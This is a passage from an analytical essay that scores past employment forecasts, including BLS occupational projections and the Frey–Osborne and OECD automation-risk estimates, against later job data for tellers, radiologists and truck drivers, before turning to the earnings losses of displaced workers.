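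The error in total jobs makes the latest BLS projection look more accurate than it was. For 2014–24, BLS projected 5.7 percent too few jobs overall but only about half of the growth. It expected 9.8 million new jobs, according to Florida Trend, and the economy added 19.2 million, according to Baker's *Fewer Immigrants Means Fewer Workers, Less Growth*. BLS attributes the gap to recovery from the 2007–09 recession and the pandemic, whereas its method assumes stable growth and full employment.

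That explanation covers the smaller part of the error. BLS had assumed a labour force of 163.8 million and 5.2 percent unemployment in 2024, but the actual figures were about 168 million and 4 percent. The larger labour force accounts for about 4 million of the extra workers and the lower unemployment rate for about 2 million. Most of the rest probably comes from the difference between counting people and counting jobs. The labour force projection was the largest source of the error, but BLS's *Projections Evaluations Homepage* states that the bureau did not evaluate its labour force projections for 2014–24.

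### Growth foreseen, decline missed

BLS projections have been much less accurate for individual occupations. Rosenthal reports that BLS got the direction of change right for 84 percent of the occupations it could check in the projections to 1975, 78 percent in 1970–80, 81 percent in 1980–90 and 72 percent in 1984–95. Accuracy did not improve despite better data and more elaborate models.

The evaluations of three sets contain enough detail to separate the occupations that grew from those that shrank:

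| Projection | Occupations that grew | Growth foreseen | Occupations that shrank | Decline foreseen | Direction right | Score for "every occupation will grow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–80 | 46 | 44 (96%) | 18 | 6 (33%) | 78% | 72% |
| 1984–95 | 231 | 215 (93%) | 117 | 37 (32%) | 72% | 66% |
| 1988–2000 | 232 | 202 (87%) | 106 | 32 (30%) | 69% | 69% |

In each set of projections, BLS failed to predict about two-thirds of the occupational declines, so its accuracy on whether occupations would grow or shrink was bound to fall as more of them shrank. For 1988–2000, it got the direction right for 234 of 338 occupations. Predicting growth for every occupation would have been right for 232.

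The sizes of the errors show the same weakness but exaggerate it. Carey and Kasunic found that the 1970–80 projections were off by an average of 38.4 percent for occupations that shrank and 16.1 percent for those that grew. Part of that gap arises because each error is calculated as a percentage of actual employment. For example, a projection of no change is 50 percent off for an occupation that doubles and 100 percent off for one that halves.

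BLS projected far too many telephone operators and far too few bank tellers for 1980, as an earlier section described. Its 1988–2000 projection for tellers was much more accurate, with projected growth of 4.6 percent against an actual 6.2 percent.

Official projections can be late to show a decline, as they were for typists. *Evaluating the 1995 BLS projections* (Fullerton, Andreassen and colleagues, 1997) reports that BLS analysts correctly expected industries to use fewer typists but made the reduction too small. As a result, the 1984–95 projection showed the number of typists and word processors rising by 3.5 percent, when it actually fell by 28 percent. The 1988–2000 projection showed a 6 percent decline, but the number fell by 51 percent, from 985,000 to 482,000. Over the same period, BLS projected 385,000 more jobs for secretaries outside law and medicine, and employment fell by 59,000.

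Not every missed decline is real. Rosenthal points out that six of the 12 declines BLS missed for 1970–80 were in occupations that, according to the household survey, grew until 1979 and shrank only in the recession year of 1980. Several others were in small occupations, where a survey can easily show a fall that did not happen. But errors of this kind should also produce some false increases, and they cannot account for a miss rate that stayed near two-thirds through three evaluations.

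### Why the bureau underestimates change

To find out which step of the method caused the errors, Alpert and Auyer recalculated the 2000 projections twice. The original projections were off by an average of 23.2 percent. Using the actual size of every industry with the projected staffing patterns only reduced the average error to 22.6 percent. Using the actual staffing patterns with the projected industry sizes reduced it to 9.3 percent. Most of the error therefore came from the third step, where analysts have to judge how technology will affect particular jobs.

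BLS expected the number of petrol station attendants to grow by 7 percent, but it fell by 55 percent as stations switched to self-service. The error was mostly in the projected staffing pattern, since the industry projection was nearly right. For sewing machine operators in clothing factories, the error was in the industry projection. BLS foresaw both imports and labour-saving machinery but underestimated their effect, projecting a decline of 14 percent when the actual decline was 52 percent.

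The bureau's instructions to its analysts made declines hard to project. For the 1988–2000 projections, a change of 5 to 9 percent in an occupation's share of an industry counted as small, 10 to 19 percent as moderate, and 20 percent or more as significant. BLS expected total employment to grow by 15.3 percent, and in an industry growing at that rate, an occupation's share has to fall by more than 13 percent before its number of jobs falls (1 − 1/1.153 = 0.133). An analyst who expected computers to have a "small" effect on an occupation in such an industry was therefore still projecting growth. Typists' share of all employment fell by about 60 percent, three times the threshold for the scale's top category. BLS later extended the scale, and "very large" now means 50 percent or more.

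Caution of this sort can also make projections too pessimistic. BLS expected 39 of the 338 occupations to grow by more than 30 percent, and 107 did. It also overestimated automation in many manual jobs. It expected barcode readers to hold cashiers to average growth, but the number of cashiers rose by 42 percent. It expected the number of hand packers to fall by 12 percent, but it rose by 60 percent.

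Some changes could not have been predicted by any method. BLS expected 54 percent more travel agents by 2000, based on growth in business travel and incomes. Travel and incomes did grow, but customers began booking online and the number of agents fell by 6 percent. Extending the trend would have failed too, because the number of agents had increased by more than a third between 1984 and 1995.

### Bishop and Carter's criticism

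The most serious outside criticism was that BLS underestimated the share of job growth that would come from skilled work. In August 1981 BLS projected that professional, technical and managerial jobs would provide 28 percent of employment growth from 1978 to 1990, and factory operatives, labourers and service workers 34 percent. Bishop and Carter (1991), in *How Accurate Are Recent BLS Occupational Projections?*, found that by 1989 the skilled jobs had provided 52 percent of the growth and the less skilled ones 9 percent.

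According to Bishop and Carter's *The Deskilling vs Upskilling Debate* (1990), the education researchers Henry Levin and Russell Rumberger used BLS job projections to argue that most new jobs would need little schooling. BLS also forecast a large surplus of college graduates, but the extra pay that young graduates earned over people with only a high school education rose by 23 to 26 percentage points.

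Bishop and Carter, both at Cornell University, blamed a change in method. In the 1970s BLS had extended past trends in staffing patterns unless it had a reason not to, but for the 1990 projections it mostly kept the patterns constant unless it had a reason to change them. They wrote that analysts saw projecting a big change as "going out on a limb".

BLS had two reasons for the switch. It had just moved to a new survey of employers and had only one round of data from most states, so it had no reliable trend to extend. Its own evaluation of the 1980 projections, by Carey and Kasunic, had also concluded that extending trends helped little. The average error was 22.4 percent with trends and 22.9 percent with staffing patterns frozen at their 1970 values. If Bishop and Carter are right, BLS acted on that conclusion in the decade when doing so did the most harm.

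To show what BLS could have done, Bishop and Carter extended the 1972–80 trend in 12 broad groups' shares of employment to 1989. Their figures missed each group's growth by 6.5 percentage points on average, compared with about 13 for the BLS projections. The comparison somewhat favours Bishop and Carter because they started from 1980, while BLS started from 1978. Blue-collar jobs were unusually scarce in 1980 because of a recession, which happened to tilt their trend the right way. When they corrected for the business cycle, their average error rose to 8.4 points, still much lower than BLS's. The size of BLS's error also depends on the survey used to measure it. Against the household survey, BLS had underestimated professional jobs by 1.9 million, but against the survey of employers, it had made no error for professional and technical jobs combined. Against both surveys, it had underestimated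 managers and overestimated less skilled work.

BLS published the criticism in its journal, the *Monthly Labor Review*, with an editor's note that welcomed it and promised a full evaluation in 1992. *Evaluating the 1990 projections of occupational employment* largely agreed with the criticism. It found that the projections were conservative, giving average growth to too many occupations and underestimating most of the fast-growing ones. Saunders (1992), a BLS economist, assessed the industry projections for 1990 and wrote that they often missed major structural shifts. The bureau then became more willing to project declines. According to Rosenthal, it projected them for 39 occupations in the 1984–95 set and 125 in the 1996–2006 set.

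Bishop and Carter also made their own forecast, that professional, technical and managerial jobs would provide 71 percent of employment growth to 2000. BLS projected 44 percent. Alpert and Auyer's figures, which come mainly from employers, put the actual share at 38 percent, close to the BLS projection and far from Bishop and Carter's. The household survey, which Bishop and Carter had used, put it at a little over 60 percent, closer to their forecast. Many people evidently call themselves managers or professionals when their employers would not, so a forecast about skilled work should specify which survey will be used to check it.

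### The projections against simple rules

One way to judge whether BLS projections are worth making is to compare them with straight lines drawn through past figures. For 1970–80, the straight lines were more accurate in 46 of 64 occupations. But they missed by so much in some large occupations that BLS was more accurate when errors were weighted by number of workers. The weighted error was 14.1 percent for BLS and 15.1 percent for the straight lines.

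BLS now compares itself with the assumption that every occupation keeps its present share of employment. It adds up the gaps between projected and actual shares, in percentage points, which gives twice the dissimilarity index. Stekler and Thomas made the same comparison for 2000, and doubling their results puts all four sets on one scale:

| Projection | Broad groups: BLS | Broad groups: shares unchanged | Detailed occupations: BLS | Detailed occupations: shares unchanged |
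|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–2000 | 4.2 | 6.2 | 15.3 | 16.9 |
| 2006–16 | 6.7 | 9.6 | 14.5 | 15.8 |
| 2012–22 | 8.7 | 10.1 | 17.1 | 17.8 |
| 2014–24 | 9.6 | 11.5 | 19.6 | 21.1 |

BLS projections were more accurate than the comparison forecasts every time, with 14 to 32 percent less error for broad groups and 4 to 9 percent less for detailed occupations. They still failed to predict almost all the movement of workers from one detailed occupation to another, and were no better at this in 2024 than in 2000.

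In the 2014–24 evaluation, BLS also got the direction of change right for 86 percent of occupational groups, or 19 of 22. Four groups shrank, so a forecast that every group would grow would have been right for 18. The published counts do not quite reconcile, perhaps because BLS rounded a group that barely changed. The 86 percent is not comparable with the 72 percent for 1984–95, which covers 348 separate occupations. For broad groups, BLS got the direction right for seven of nine in 1970–80, all nine in 1984–95 and eight of nine in 1988–2000.

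Office software should affect clerical workers more than any other occupational group. The share of workers in office and administrative jobs fell by about 2.1 percentage points between 2014 and 2024, and BLS projected less than a third of that fall. It projected about two-thirds of the fall in the share of production workers, which had been declining for longer.

BLS's projections by industry look better than they should because BLS compares them with a weak baseline. According to BLS's *Industry Projections Evaluation*, it missed the 2024 number of jobs on non-farm payrolls by 6.0 percent, and a naive model missed it by 13.0 percent. BLS's *Methods of Projections Evaluation* defines that model as a straight line through the ten years before the projection, which included the 2007–09 recession. The model projected that construction would shrink to 3.5 million jobs, but it had 8.2 million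 in 2024. Overall, the model was slightly less accurate than assuming no change since 2014. BLS got the direction right for 11 of 16 sectors. Manufacturing was one of the five it got wrong. BLS projected a fall to 11.4 million jobs, and the number rose to 12.8 million.

### Reading a projection for a single job

A BLS projection of total employment ten years ahead should fall within about 7 percent of the actual figure, unless there is a slump as bad as the pandemic in the target year. The projection for a single occupation is much weaker evidence for an official's assurance that its workers are safe. About a quarter of the occupations that BLS expected to grow between 1984 and 1995 shrank, as did about a quarter of those it expected to grow between 1988 and 2000. Around a third of all the occupations shrank in each period, so those projected to grow were only slightly less likely to shrink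 than average.

Projected declines are more informative, but they don't always happen. BLS expected 51 occupations to shrink by at least 4 percent between 1988 and 2000, and 25 did, about twice the rate for occupations in general. Ten of the 51 grew by more than 30 percent.

The handbook phrase "about as fast as average" gave young people very little information. BLS applied it to 101 occupations for 1988–2000, of which 21 grew at roughly the average rate, 20 shrank, and 22 grew much faster than average. BLS was better at predicting strong growth. Of the 20 occupations it expected to grow fastest, only six were among the actual top 20, but 15 were in the top quarter.

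Small occupations are the hardest to predict. In the 1988–2000 projections, the average error was 32.7 percent for occupations with 25,000 to 50,000 workers and 14.5 percent for those with 500,000 or more. The surveys sample few people in a small occupation, so its recent trend is uncertain. Small occupations also tend to be concentrated in one or two industries, so errors in the projections for different industries are less likely to cancel out. Alpert and Auyer left out occupations with 25,000 workers or fewer, so the size of the error for the smallest occupations is unknown.

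## Scoring the forecasts and reassurances of 2013 to 2020

BLS projects how many workers each occupation will have, so anyone can check its projections ten years later. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of "computerisation". That figure dominated the debate after 2013 and was much harder to check. The BLS researcher Michael Handel, in *Occupational Projections, Automation, and the Future of Work*, counted more than 6,800 citations of their work by November 2020. Governments on both sides of the Atlantic responded to the figure, and some used it.

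### How Frey and Osborne reached 47 percent

Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University thought computers were no longer limited to work that a programmer could write down as rules. Machine learning lets software pick up patterns from large numbers of examples and so attempt tasks such as driving. They expected three kinds of work to remain out of reach for the next decade or two: handling objects in cluttered places, inventing things, and dealing with people.

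They and a group of machine learning researchers first judged 70 occupations by reading their task descriptions in O\*NET, a US Labor Department database. They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought current equipment could do all of its tasks, assuming enough data, and a 0 if they thought it couldn't. Cashiers and file clerks got a 1, while nurses and lawyers got a 0. They labelled only the occupations they felt most sure about.

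To extend the labels to other jobs, they took nine O\*NET ratings that matched their three kinds of difficult work:

- finger dexterity, manual dexterity and cramped work space
- originality and fine arts
- social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and caring for others

A statistical model learned how the 70 labels varied with these ratings, then gave each of 702 occupations a probability between 0 and 1. Frey and Osborne called a probability above 0.7 high risk and one below 0.3 low risk, and counted the Americans working in each group in 2010. The high-risk group had 47 percent of the workers, the middle group 19 percent and the low-risk group 33 percent.

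The 47 percent figure includes either every worker in an occupation or none, so the cut-off matters a great deal. It includes heavy truck drivers, at 0.79, but not maids, at 0.69.

Frey and Osborne tested the model a hundred times, each time training it on half of the labelled occupations and using it to classify the other half. Given one occupation labelled 1 (automatable) and one labelled 0 (not automatable), the model would score the first higher about 89 percent of the time. Handel objects that this shows only that the model can reproduce the researchers' opinions. Nobody compared those opinions with jobs that machines had actually taken over. Handel also finds some of the high scores implausible, including those for roofers, fashion models and animal breeders.

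The model's results sometimes contradicted the researchers' labels too. The researchers had labelled waiters as not automatable, but the model gave waiters a 0.94 probability of automation, so more than 2 million of them were counted in the 47 percent. Frey and Osborne saw this as a way to correct mistaken labels, but it could equally mean that nine ratings were too few to describe a waiter's work.

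### What the figure did and did not predict

Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They left out wages, the price of machines, regulation, public resistance, and the chance that workers would move to other tasks in the same job. Their horizon was "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". Read that way, their 47 percent figure is an estimate of exposure to automation, so employment figures could not disprove it.

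Other sentences in the same work make stronger predictions. Frey and Osborne treated the probability scale as a rough timeline, with the highest-scoring occupations automated first. They described a first wave in which computers would probably replace most transport and logistics workers and most office support staff. Readers who took the study for a forecast were exaggerating, but passages like these gave them some encouragement. As with any conditional statement, it is fair to give two verdicts. The 47 percent cannot be scored as stated, but the first wave can be, because Frey and Osborne named the groups of workers and the direction of change.

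Frey and Osborne also predicted that computers, which had been reducing the number of middle-wage jobs, would begin to take over low-paid, low-skilled work.

### How the OECD reached 9 and 14 percent

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, commissioned a reply. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) argued that machines take over tasks and that people with the same job title do different tasks. Frey and Osborne had scored bookkeepers at 0.98 and shop assistants at 0.92, yet only 24 percent of American bookkeepers and 4 percent of shop assistants had jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact.

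Arntz and colleagues used an international survey of adult skills that asks people what they do at work. They gave the American respondents Frey and Osborne's scores, estimated how the scores varied with each person's tasks, education and other characteristics, and used that relationship to predict a score for every respondent in 21 countries. On average across the countries, 9 percent of workers scored above 70 percent. The share was also 9 percent in the United States, and it ranged from 6 percent in Korea to 12 percent in Austria.

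To see why the total dropped so far, suppose ten bookkeepers share a score of 0.98, so all ten count as high risk. If scoring them individually spreads them between 0.4 and 0.9, perhaps three still count. Part of the drop reflects real differences between jobs, and part comes from the technique, because predictions from this kind of model bunch towards the middle and the estimate counts only people above a high cut-off.

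Two years later, Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018), in *Automation, skills use and training*, used more detailed occupation codes and followed Frey and Osborne's list of difficult tasks more closely. They found an average of 14 percent across 32 countries and, as the OECD's Raphaela Hyee reports, 10 percent for the United States.

These estimates are not independent evidence, because they all derive from the same 70 labels. If the Oxford researchers misjudged what machines could do, the OECD's estimates contain the same error. Like the higher number, the lower ones were not forecasts. Arntz and colleagues warned readers not to equate jobs at risk with expected losses, because firms adopt technology slowly, workers switch tasks, and new technology creates demand of its own. They did predict, without giving numbers, that automation was unlikely to destroy large numbers of jobs and that workers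 with few qualifications would bear most of the burden.

### What officials said in reply

President Obama's economic advisers published their main answer, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, in December 2016. They quoted the range of 9 to 47 percent without choosing a figure. They pointed out that American businesses already destroyed about 6 percent of jobs every three months and created slightly more, and that the economy had repeatedly coped with change on that scale. But they said much would depend on how fast the losses came and how concentrated they were. They thought automation was compatible with high employment, given the right policies.

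The same advisers also used Frey and Osborne's scores to issue warnings, both in the *Economic Report of the President* earlier that year and again in December. In December they wrote that 83 percent of jobs paying under $20 an hour would come under pressure from automation, compared with 4 percent of those paying over $40. They also calculated that self-driving vehicles could threaten or substantially alter 2.2 to 3.1 million driving jobs, but did not say when.

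Steven Mnuchin, President Trump's first Treasury Secretary, was far less cautious. In March 2017 he told Axios that the loss of American jobs to AI was 50 to 100 years away and not on his radar screen. He later said he had been thinking of something like R2-D2, the robot in *Star Wars*, and agreed that robotics and self-driving cars were nearer.

The German labour ministry's white paper on the future of work, also from late 2016, relied on a model of the labour market in 2030. In that model, faster digitalisation eliminated about 750,000 jobs in some industries and created about a million in others, a net gain of 250,000.

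### Employment to 2026

American unemployment averaged 7.4 percent in 2013, 4.9 percent in 2016 and 3.7 percent in 2019. It stayed between 4 and 5 percent throughout 2025 and was 4.3 percent in January 2026. The share of Americans aged 25 to 54 with jobs, which population ageing distorts less, rose from about 76 percent in 2013 to 80 percent in 2019 and nearly 81 percent in 2025. The number of Germans in work rose from about 43.7 million in 2016 to about 46 million in 2025.

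| Statement | Verdict at the end of 2019 | Verdict in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne's 47 percent, heard as a forecast of job losses | Failing | Failing, with up to seven years left |
| White House: high employment is possible | Held | Held |
| White House: low-paid jobs face the most pressure | Failing | Failing |
| Mnuchin: AI will not take jobs for 50 to 100 years | Holding | Failed for particular workers |
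| Germany: faster digitalisation adds 250,000 jobs by 2030 | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored |

The White House claim was easy to get right, because anyone who assumed that unemployment would stay at its 2016 level would have done as well. The advisers had also hedged by calling for the right policies. Unemployment reached 14.8 percent in April 2020, and someone scoring the claim that month might have judged the warnings correct. But the pandemic caused the rise, and the rate was back to 3.6 percent by 2022.

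Job creation has been much weaker since. According to revised figures, American employers added fewer than 200,000 jobs in all of 2025. Lower immigration explains part of the slowdown, because it reduces both the number of workers and the demand for what they make. Unemployment rose only slightly, so the verdict still holds, but by a smaller margin than it would have in 2022.

The warning about low-paid work has proved less accurate than the reassurance. After 2019, wages at the bottom of the American pay scale rose faster than wages in the middle. Employers were short of cooks, cleaners and warehouse staff, and many of these jobs had high scores for automation risk.

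Whether Mnuchin was right depends on what he meant by "taking jobs." Employers attributed about 55,000 of the roughly 1.2 million job cuts they announced in 2025 to AI, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Some employers may have blamed AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and economists still disagree about whether generative AI has reduced hiring. But even a few real cases would disprove a claim that no such losses would happen before 2067. If Mnuchin meant mass unemployment, his claim stands for now, but it can't be fully scored until 2067.

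The German figure compares two scenarios, one with fast digitalisation and one with slower change. Total employment rose by more than 2 million, but that does not show whether it would have risen less if firms had digitalised more slowly.

### Handel's study of the occupations used as examples

Writers on automation rarely relied on national totals and instead illustrated their arguments with particular jobs, so in 2022 Handel published a study for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) of what had happened to those jobs. Handel collected the occupations named as vulnerable in four widely cited works and found official figures for 27 of them. Ten, such as cleaners, surgeons and truck drivers, had probably felt little effect from older computers. The other 17, including cashiers, telemarketers and programmers, had already been through earlier waves of office software and the internet. Handel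 compared each occupation's growth in 1999–2009 and 2008–18 with BLS's projections for 2008–18 and 2019–29.

| Group | Projected growth, 2008–18 | Actual growth, 2008–18 | Projected growth, 2019–29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 occupations mainly exposed to new AI and robots | 8.7% | 13.9% | 5.8% |
| 17 occupations also exposed to older computing | 7.1% | 2.7% | −1.8% |
| All 27 | 7.8% | 7.5% | 1.6% |
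| All US occupations | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.7% |

Handel concluded that these jobs showed no general tendency towards rapid loss, and that most of those in decline had been declining before the recent advances in AI. The first conclusion is right for the group, but fast food workers and the labourers who move freight and stock supplied 86 percent of the growth among the ten occupations. Employment in the other eight grew by 3.4 percent overall, about half the national rate.

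The close match between 7.8 and 7.5 percent also depends on large errors that cancelled out. BLS projected that the number of telemarketers would fall by 11 percent, but it halved. It projected a 3 percent fall in programmers, whose number fell by 41 percent, and a slight decline in freight and stock labourers, whose number grew by 27.5 percent. Of the 26 occupations with figures for the decade, 12 shrank, and BLS had foreseen the decline in four of them. That is the same one-in-three success rate as in its projections to 1980, 1995 and 2000. Handel wrote that the record gave no reason to think BLS systematically underestimates job losses, which is true of the total but not of single occupations.

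Handel also found that 81 of the 669 occupations that could be followed from 1999 to 2018 lost more than 45 percent of their jobs. Those losses came to 4.4 million jobs, or 3.8 percent of all jobs in 1999, while total employment in the 669 occupations rose by 19.5 million. Data entry keyers, telemarketers, programmers and sewing machine operators lost the most jobs, which suggests that older technology, offshoring and trade mattered at least as much as AI.

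These results are strong evidence against a loss of 47 percent of jobs within twenty years, but weaker evidence about AI now, because their employment figures stop in 2019. Handel noted that software could write computer code but that the code often failed, whereas AI systems now routinely write working programs. BLS had projected 193,800 programmers for 2029, but by 2024 there were only about 121,000, although statisticians had reclassified some of them as software developers.

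### Did the scores predict anything?

If exposure scores were never forecasts, a rise in total employment doesn't prove them wrong. They should still be useful, though, and a reasonable test of that is whether high-scoring occupations did worse than low-scoring ones.

The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) applied that test to 21 countries. Between 2012 and 2019, employment grew by an average of 6 percent in the riskier half of occupations and 18 percent in the safer half. Countries with higher average risk did not have slower employment growth. The time workers had spent with their employer fell more in riskier occupations, by about one extra month over the seven years for each 10 points of added risk, after adjusting for age.

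The OECD called its scores good predictors of employment growth. On average they did put occupations in the right order, with exceptions such as food preparation assistants, the riskiest occupation at 50 percent, which had the second-fastest growth. But clerical and craft jobs had been declining for decades, so extending the old trend might have worked equally well, and the OECD did not test that. Handel compared Frey and Osborne's scores with BLS projections and found that BLS better predicted how the three risk groups would change in size over eight years. On the BLS figures, the high-risk group's share of employment would fall by 2 to 4 percentage points between 2010 and 2030.

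The forecast by Arntz and colleagues held for total employment, but their warning about less qualified workers held only in part. In 2012, 74 percent of workers with little education were in the riskier half of occupations, compared with 13 percent of the highly educated. By 2019 the less educated were even more concentrated in the riskiest jobs. But their employment rate kept pace with everyone else's, largely because the group had shrunk.

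ITIF's *Oops*, a commentary from the Washington think tank, is an example of how not to score an exposure estimate. ITIF described the 47 percent as the share of jobs that technology would probably eliminate, and answered that the economy had added 16 million jobs since 2013. It then reported a correlation of 0.26 between scores and job losses, which means that the scores accounted for about 7 percent of the variation between occupations. That is a useful finding. But ITIF also presented insurance underwriters, whose number grew by 16.4 percent, as the occupation at highest risk. In Frey and Osborne's ranking, the highest risk belongs to telemarketers, the occupation that halved. (Even that success came for the wrong reason, because BLS attributes most of the decline to caller ID and "do not call" registers.)

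### Bank tellers

Bank tellers became the standard example used to show that machines do not destroy jobs, because their number rose while banks were installing cash machines. Frey and Osborne nevertheless gave tellers a 0.98 probability of computerisation. In 2008 BLS counted about 600,000 tellers and expected 6 percent more by 2018. Instead, the number fell by about a fifth over that period, to roughly 470,000, and by 2025 it was 339,200. In the 1970s BLS had projected far too few tellers.

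The table uses the counts given earlier for 1970, 1980 and 2010, which come from different series and are only roughly comparable.

| Counting from | Change by 2010 | Change by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 (about 300,000 tellers) | Up about 80% | Up 13% |
| 1980 (500,000) | Up 10% | Down 32% |
| 2010 (550,000) | | Down 38% |

Teller jobs had survived thirty years of automation by 2010, but an official who cited them then as evidence that automation leaves jobs intact would have been badly wrong about the next fifteen years. New branches had made up for the smaller staff in each one, until customers moved online and banks stopped adding branches.

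Frey and Osborne's forecast was more accurate than BLS's in this case, but it is less clear whether their reasoning was right. Most of the work moved to websites and phone apps that run on ordinary rule-based software, though depositing a cheque by phone depends on software that can read handwriting, an early use of machine learning.

### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. A paper in a leading radiology journal went further and suggested that "in a few years there may be no specialty called radiology". Software later matched or beat specialists on many image-reading tests.

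According to the American Medical Association counts that Handel used, the United States had 36,493 radiologists treating patients in 2016 and 37,068 in 2019. The number was about 37,500 in 2023 by a count based on enrolment in Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, though the two sources are not strictly comparable. Hospitals offered a record number of training posts in diagnostic radiology in 2025. The five-year version of Hinton's prediction failed, and the ten-year version, which runs out in 2026, has failed too unless the number of radiologists has collapsed within months. In 2025 Hinton said the prediction had been too broad and wrong about the timing, but right about the direction.

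Radiologists fell from 4.55 percent of American physicians in 2010 to 4.26 percent in 2019, which could be read as support for Hinton. If their share had held steady, there would have been about 2,500 more radiologists. But the share began falling in 2011, before the software was useful, and fell steadily after that. Changes in what insurers pay for scans and in the age at which radiologists retire are more likely causes than the software.

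Besides reading images, radiologists decide which scan to order, perform procedures and discuss findings with other doctors. An ageing population needs more scans, and faster reading makes it practical to order more. The case doesn't count against Frey and Osborne's 47 percent, though some people cite it that way, because the figure didn't include radiologists. Frey and Osborne scored physicians and surgeons at 0.0042, close to the bottom of their list.

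### Truck drivers

Heavy truck drivers are in the 47 percent, and for several years they were the usual example of a job about to disappear. The White House estimated that 80 to 100 percent of their jobs could be threatened or substantially altered. That wording fits almost any outcome, from mass layoffs to new equipment in the cab, so the claim cannot be scored as written.

As a forecast of job losses, it has failed so far. The number of heavy truck drivers rose from 1.80 million in 2008 to 1.96 million in 2018 and about 2.24 million in 2024. BLS had expected only 2.06 million by 2029. The growth looks much larger if measured from 2010, when a recession had cut the number to 1.6 million. From 1999 to 2009 the number fell 0.5 percent, but self-driving trucks could not have caused that decline because none were on the road.

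Some of the alarm came from a careless choice of occupational category. Handel notes that estimates of 3 million threatened drivers used a broad category that includes delivery and sales drivers. The narrower category had 1.7 million drivers at the time, and some of them drove cement mixers or other vehicles that never make the long motorway trips most suitable for automation.

Frey and Osborne wrote in 2013 that self-driving technology was arriving quickly. The company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver only in the spring of 2025, and within weeks it put an observer back in the cab at the request of the truck's manufacturer. A few trucks could not have changed a workforce of more than two million. The employment figures to 2024 therefore show that the forecasters were wrong about when driverless trucks would arrive, but offer almost no evidence about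 what will happen to drivers once the trucks are common.

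## Checking what happened to displaced workers and to the help they were promised

Most assurances about automation include a second promise, that workers who lose their jobs will find other work and get help finding it. A count of truck drivers can't test this promise because it doesn't show what happens to a driver who loses the job. Officials rarely attach a number or a date to the promise. Checking it means asking whether governments created the help, whether it reached the people who had lost their jobs, and whether those people did better than similar people who didn't get it.

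### Miners and farm workers

Howard Bowen, who chaired the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, admitted in the introduction to its 1966 report that the record was poor. Coal-mining employment fell by 46 percent between 1947 and 1954, as mines bought better machines and customers switched to oil and gas. "Appalachia is evidence of our failure to cope with it," Bowen wrote of the coal-dependent mountain region.

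The commission thought displacement had been most severe in farming. Farms lost 42 percent of their owners and workers between 1947 and 1964, because productivity rose by 5.7 percent a year while output rose by only 1.4 percent. Those who left with a decent education did well, but the commission wrote that too many of the others "exchanged rural poverty for an urban ghetto". Many were Black workers who reached the cities just as slow growth was making jobs scarce.

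Vickers and Ziebarth (2019), in *Lessons for Today from Past Periods of Rapid Technological Change*, take a more positive view of the move off the land, citing it as a case where many people suffered "only temporary ill effects", but they write mainly about 1860 to 1930. Over seventy years, much of the adjustment comes from farmers' children taking other jobs, which is easier than changing trades at 45. The commission did not count how many people who left farms after 1947 ended up poor, so the promise that they would find new work rates "held in part" at best.

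The commission also offered the comforting statistic that, of the roughly 8 million Americans who changed employers in 1961, 40 percent had no unemployment in between and another 25 percent were working again within four weeks. But these percentages combine people who left for something better with people who had no choice. The remaining 35 percent, who took longer, amount to 2.8 million people, and only about a third of the changes, some 2.7 million, were involuntary job losses. The figures would therefore look the same if everyone who lost a job had been out of work for more than four weeks.

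### What a layoff costs

In 1993 Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan published what became the standard estimate of how much displaced workers lose in earnings. They used Pennsylvania's quarterly earnings records, which followed the same people from 1974 to 1986. They compared workers who had spent at least six years with an employer and left while its staff was shrinking by at least 30 percent with similar workers who had not lost their jobs. Six years later the displaced workers were still earning about 25 percent less. Their pay had begun to fall three years before the layoff, so comparing their new wage with their last wage at the old job underestimates the loss.

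Most of that loss comes from lower pay in the next job, as the same three economists explained in *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?* (2005). Unemployment insurance covers only the weeks without work. A welder who finds a job as a security guard after two months may be thousands of dollars a year worse off until retirement.

Newer estimates are somewhat lower. Kenneth Couch and Dana Placzek (2010) found earnings losses of 12 to 15 percent after six years in Connecticut. Marta Lachowska, Alexandre Mas and Stephen Woodbury (2020) found losses of about 16 percent after five years among workers in Washington State who lost their jobs in the recession of 2007–09. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter (2011) found that losses were larger for men laid off when unemployment was high. Those laid off when the national rate was above 8 percent lost the equivalent of 2.8 years of their previous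 earnings over the following two decades, compared with 1.4 years for those laid off when it was below 6 percent.

These estimates cover layoffs from every cause, including imports, recessions and bad management. Automation could be worse for workers than a bankruptcy, because it reduces demand for the same skill at other firms too. It could also be milder, because a firm that buys machines is often growing and can move people to other work. James Bessen, Maarten Goos and colleagues studied Dutch firms that had made unusually large investments in automation, and found that workers already employed there lost an average of around a tenth of one year's pay over five years. Most of those workers kept their jobs, so those who left must have lost far more than the average.

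### Telephone operators and the women who came after them

*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) comes closest to isolating a machine's effect on the workers it replaces. Few occupations employed more American women in 1920 than that of telephone operator, and the country's largest employer was AT&T, the dominant telephone company. Operators connected each call by plugging wires into a board. Over the next twenty years, the industry installed mechanical switches and dial telephones in more than half of the network. Smaller cities usually switched all at once, and similar cities did so years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial service in 1924, and Lowell, ten miles away, got it in 1939.

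Feigenbaum and Gross studied 2,846 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had changed over to dial service by 1940. They found women who were telephone operators in the 1920 or 1930 census and looked for them in the next one, using family trees from a genealogy website to follow those who had married and changed their names. They compared each operator with other working women from the same neighbourhood who matched on age, race, marital status and children, then compared the gap between the two groups in cities that changed over with the gap in cities that did not. The table gives the estimated effect of the changeover after ten years, in percentage points.

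| Age when an operator | Still a telephone operator | Other job in the telephone industry | Working at all | In a lower-paying occupation, if working |
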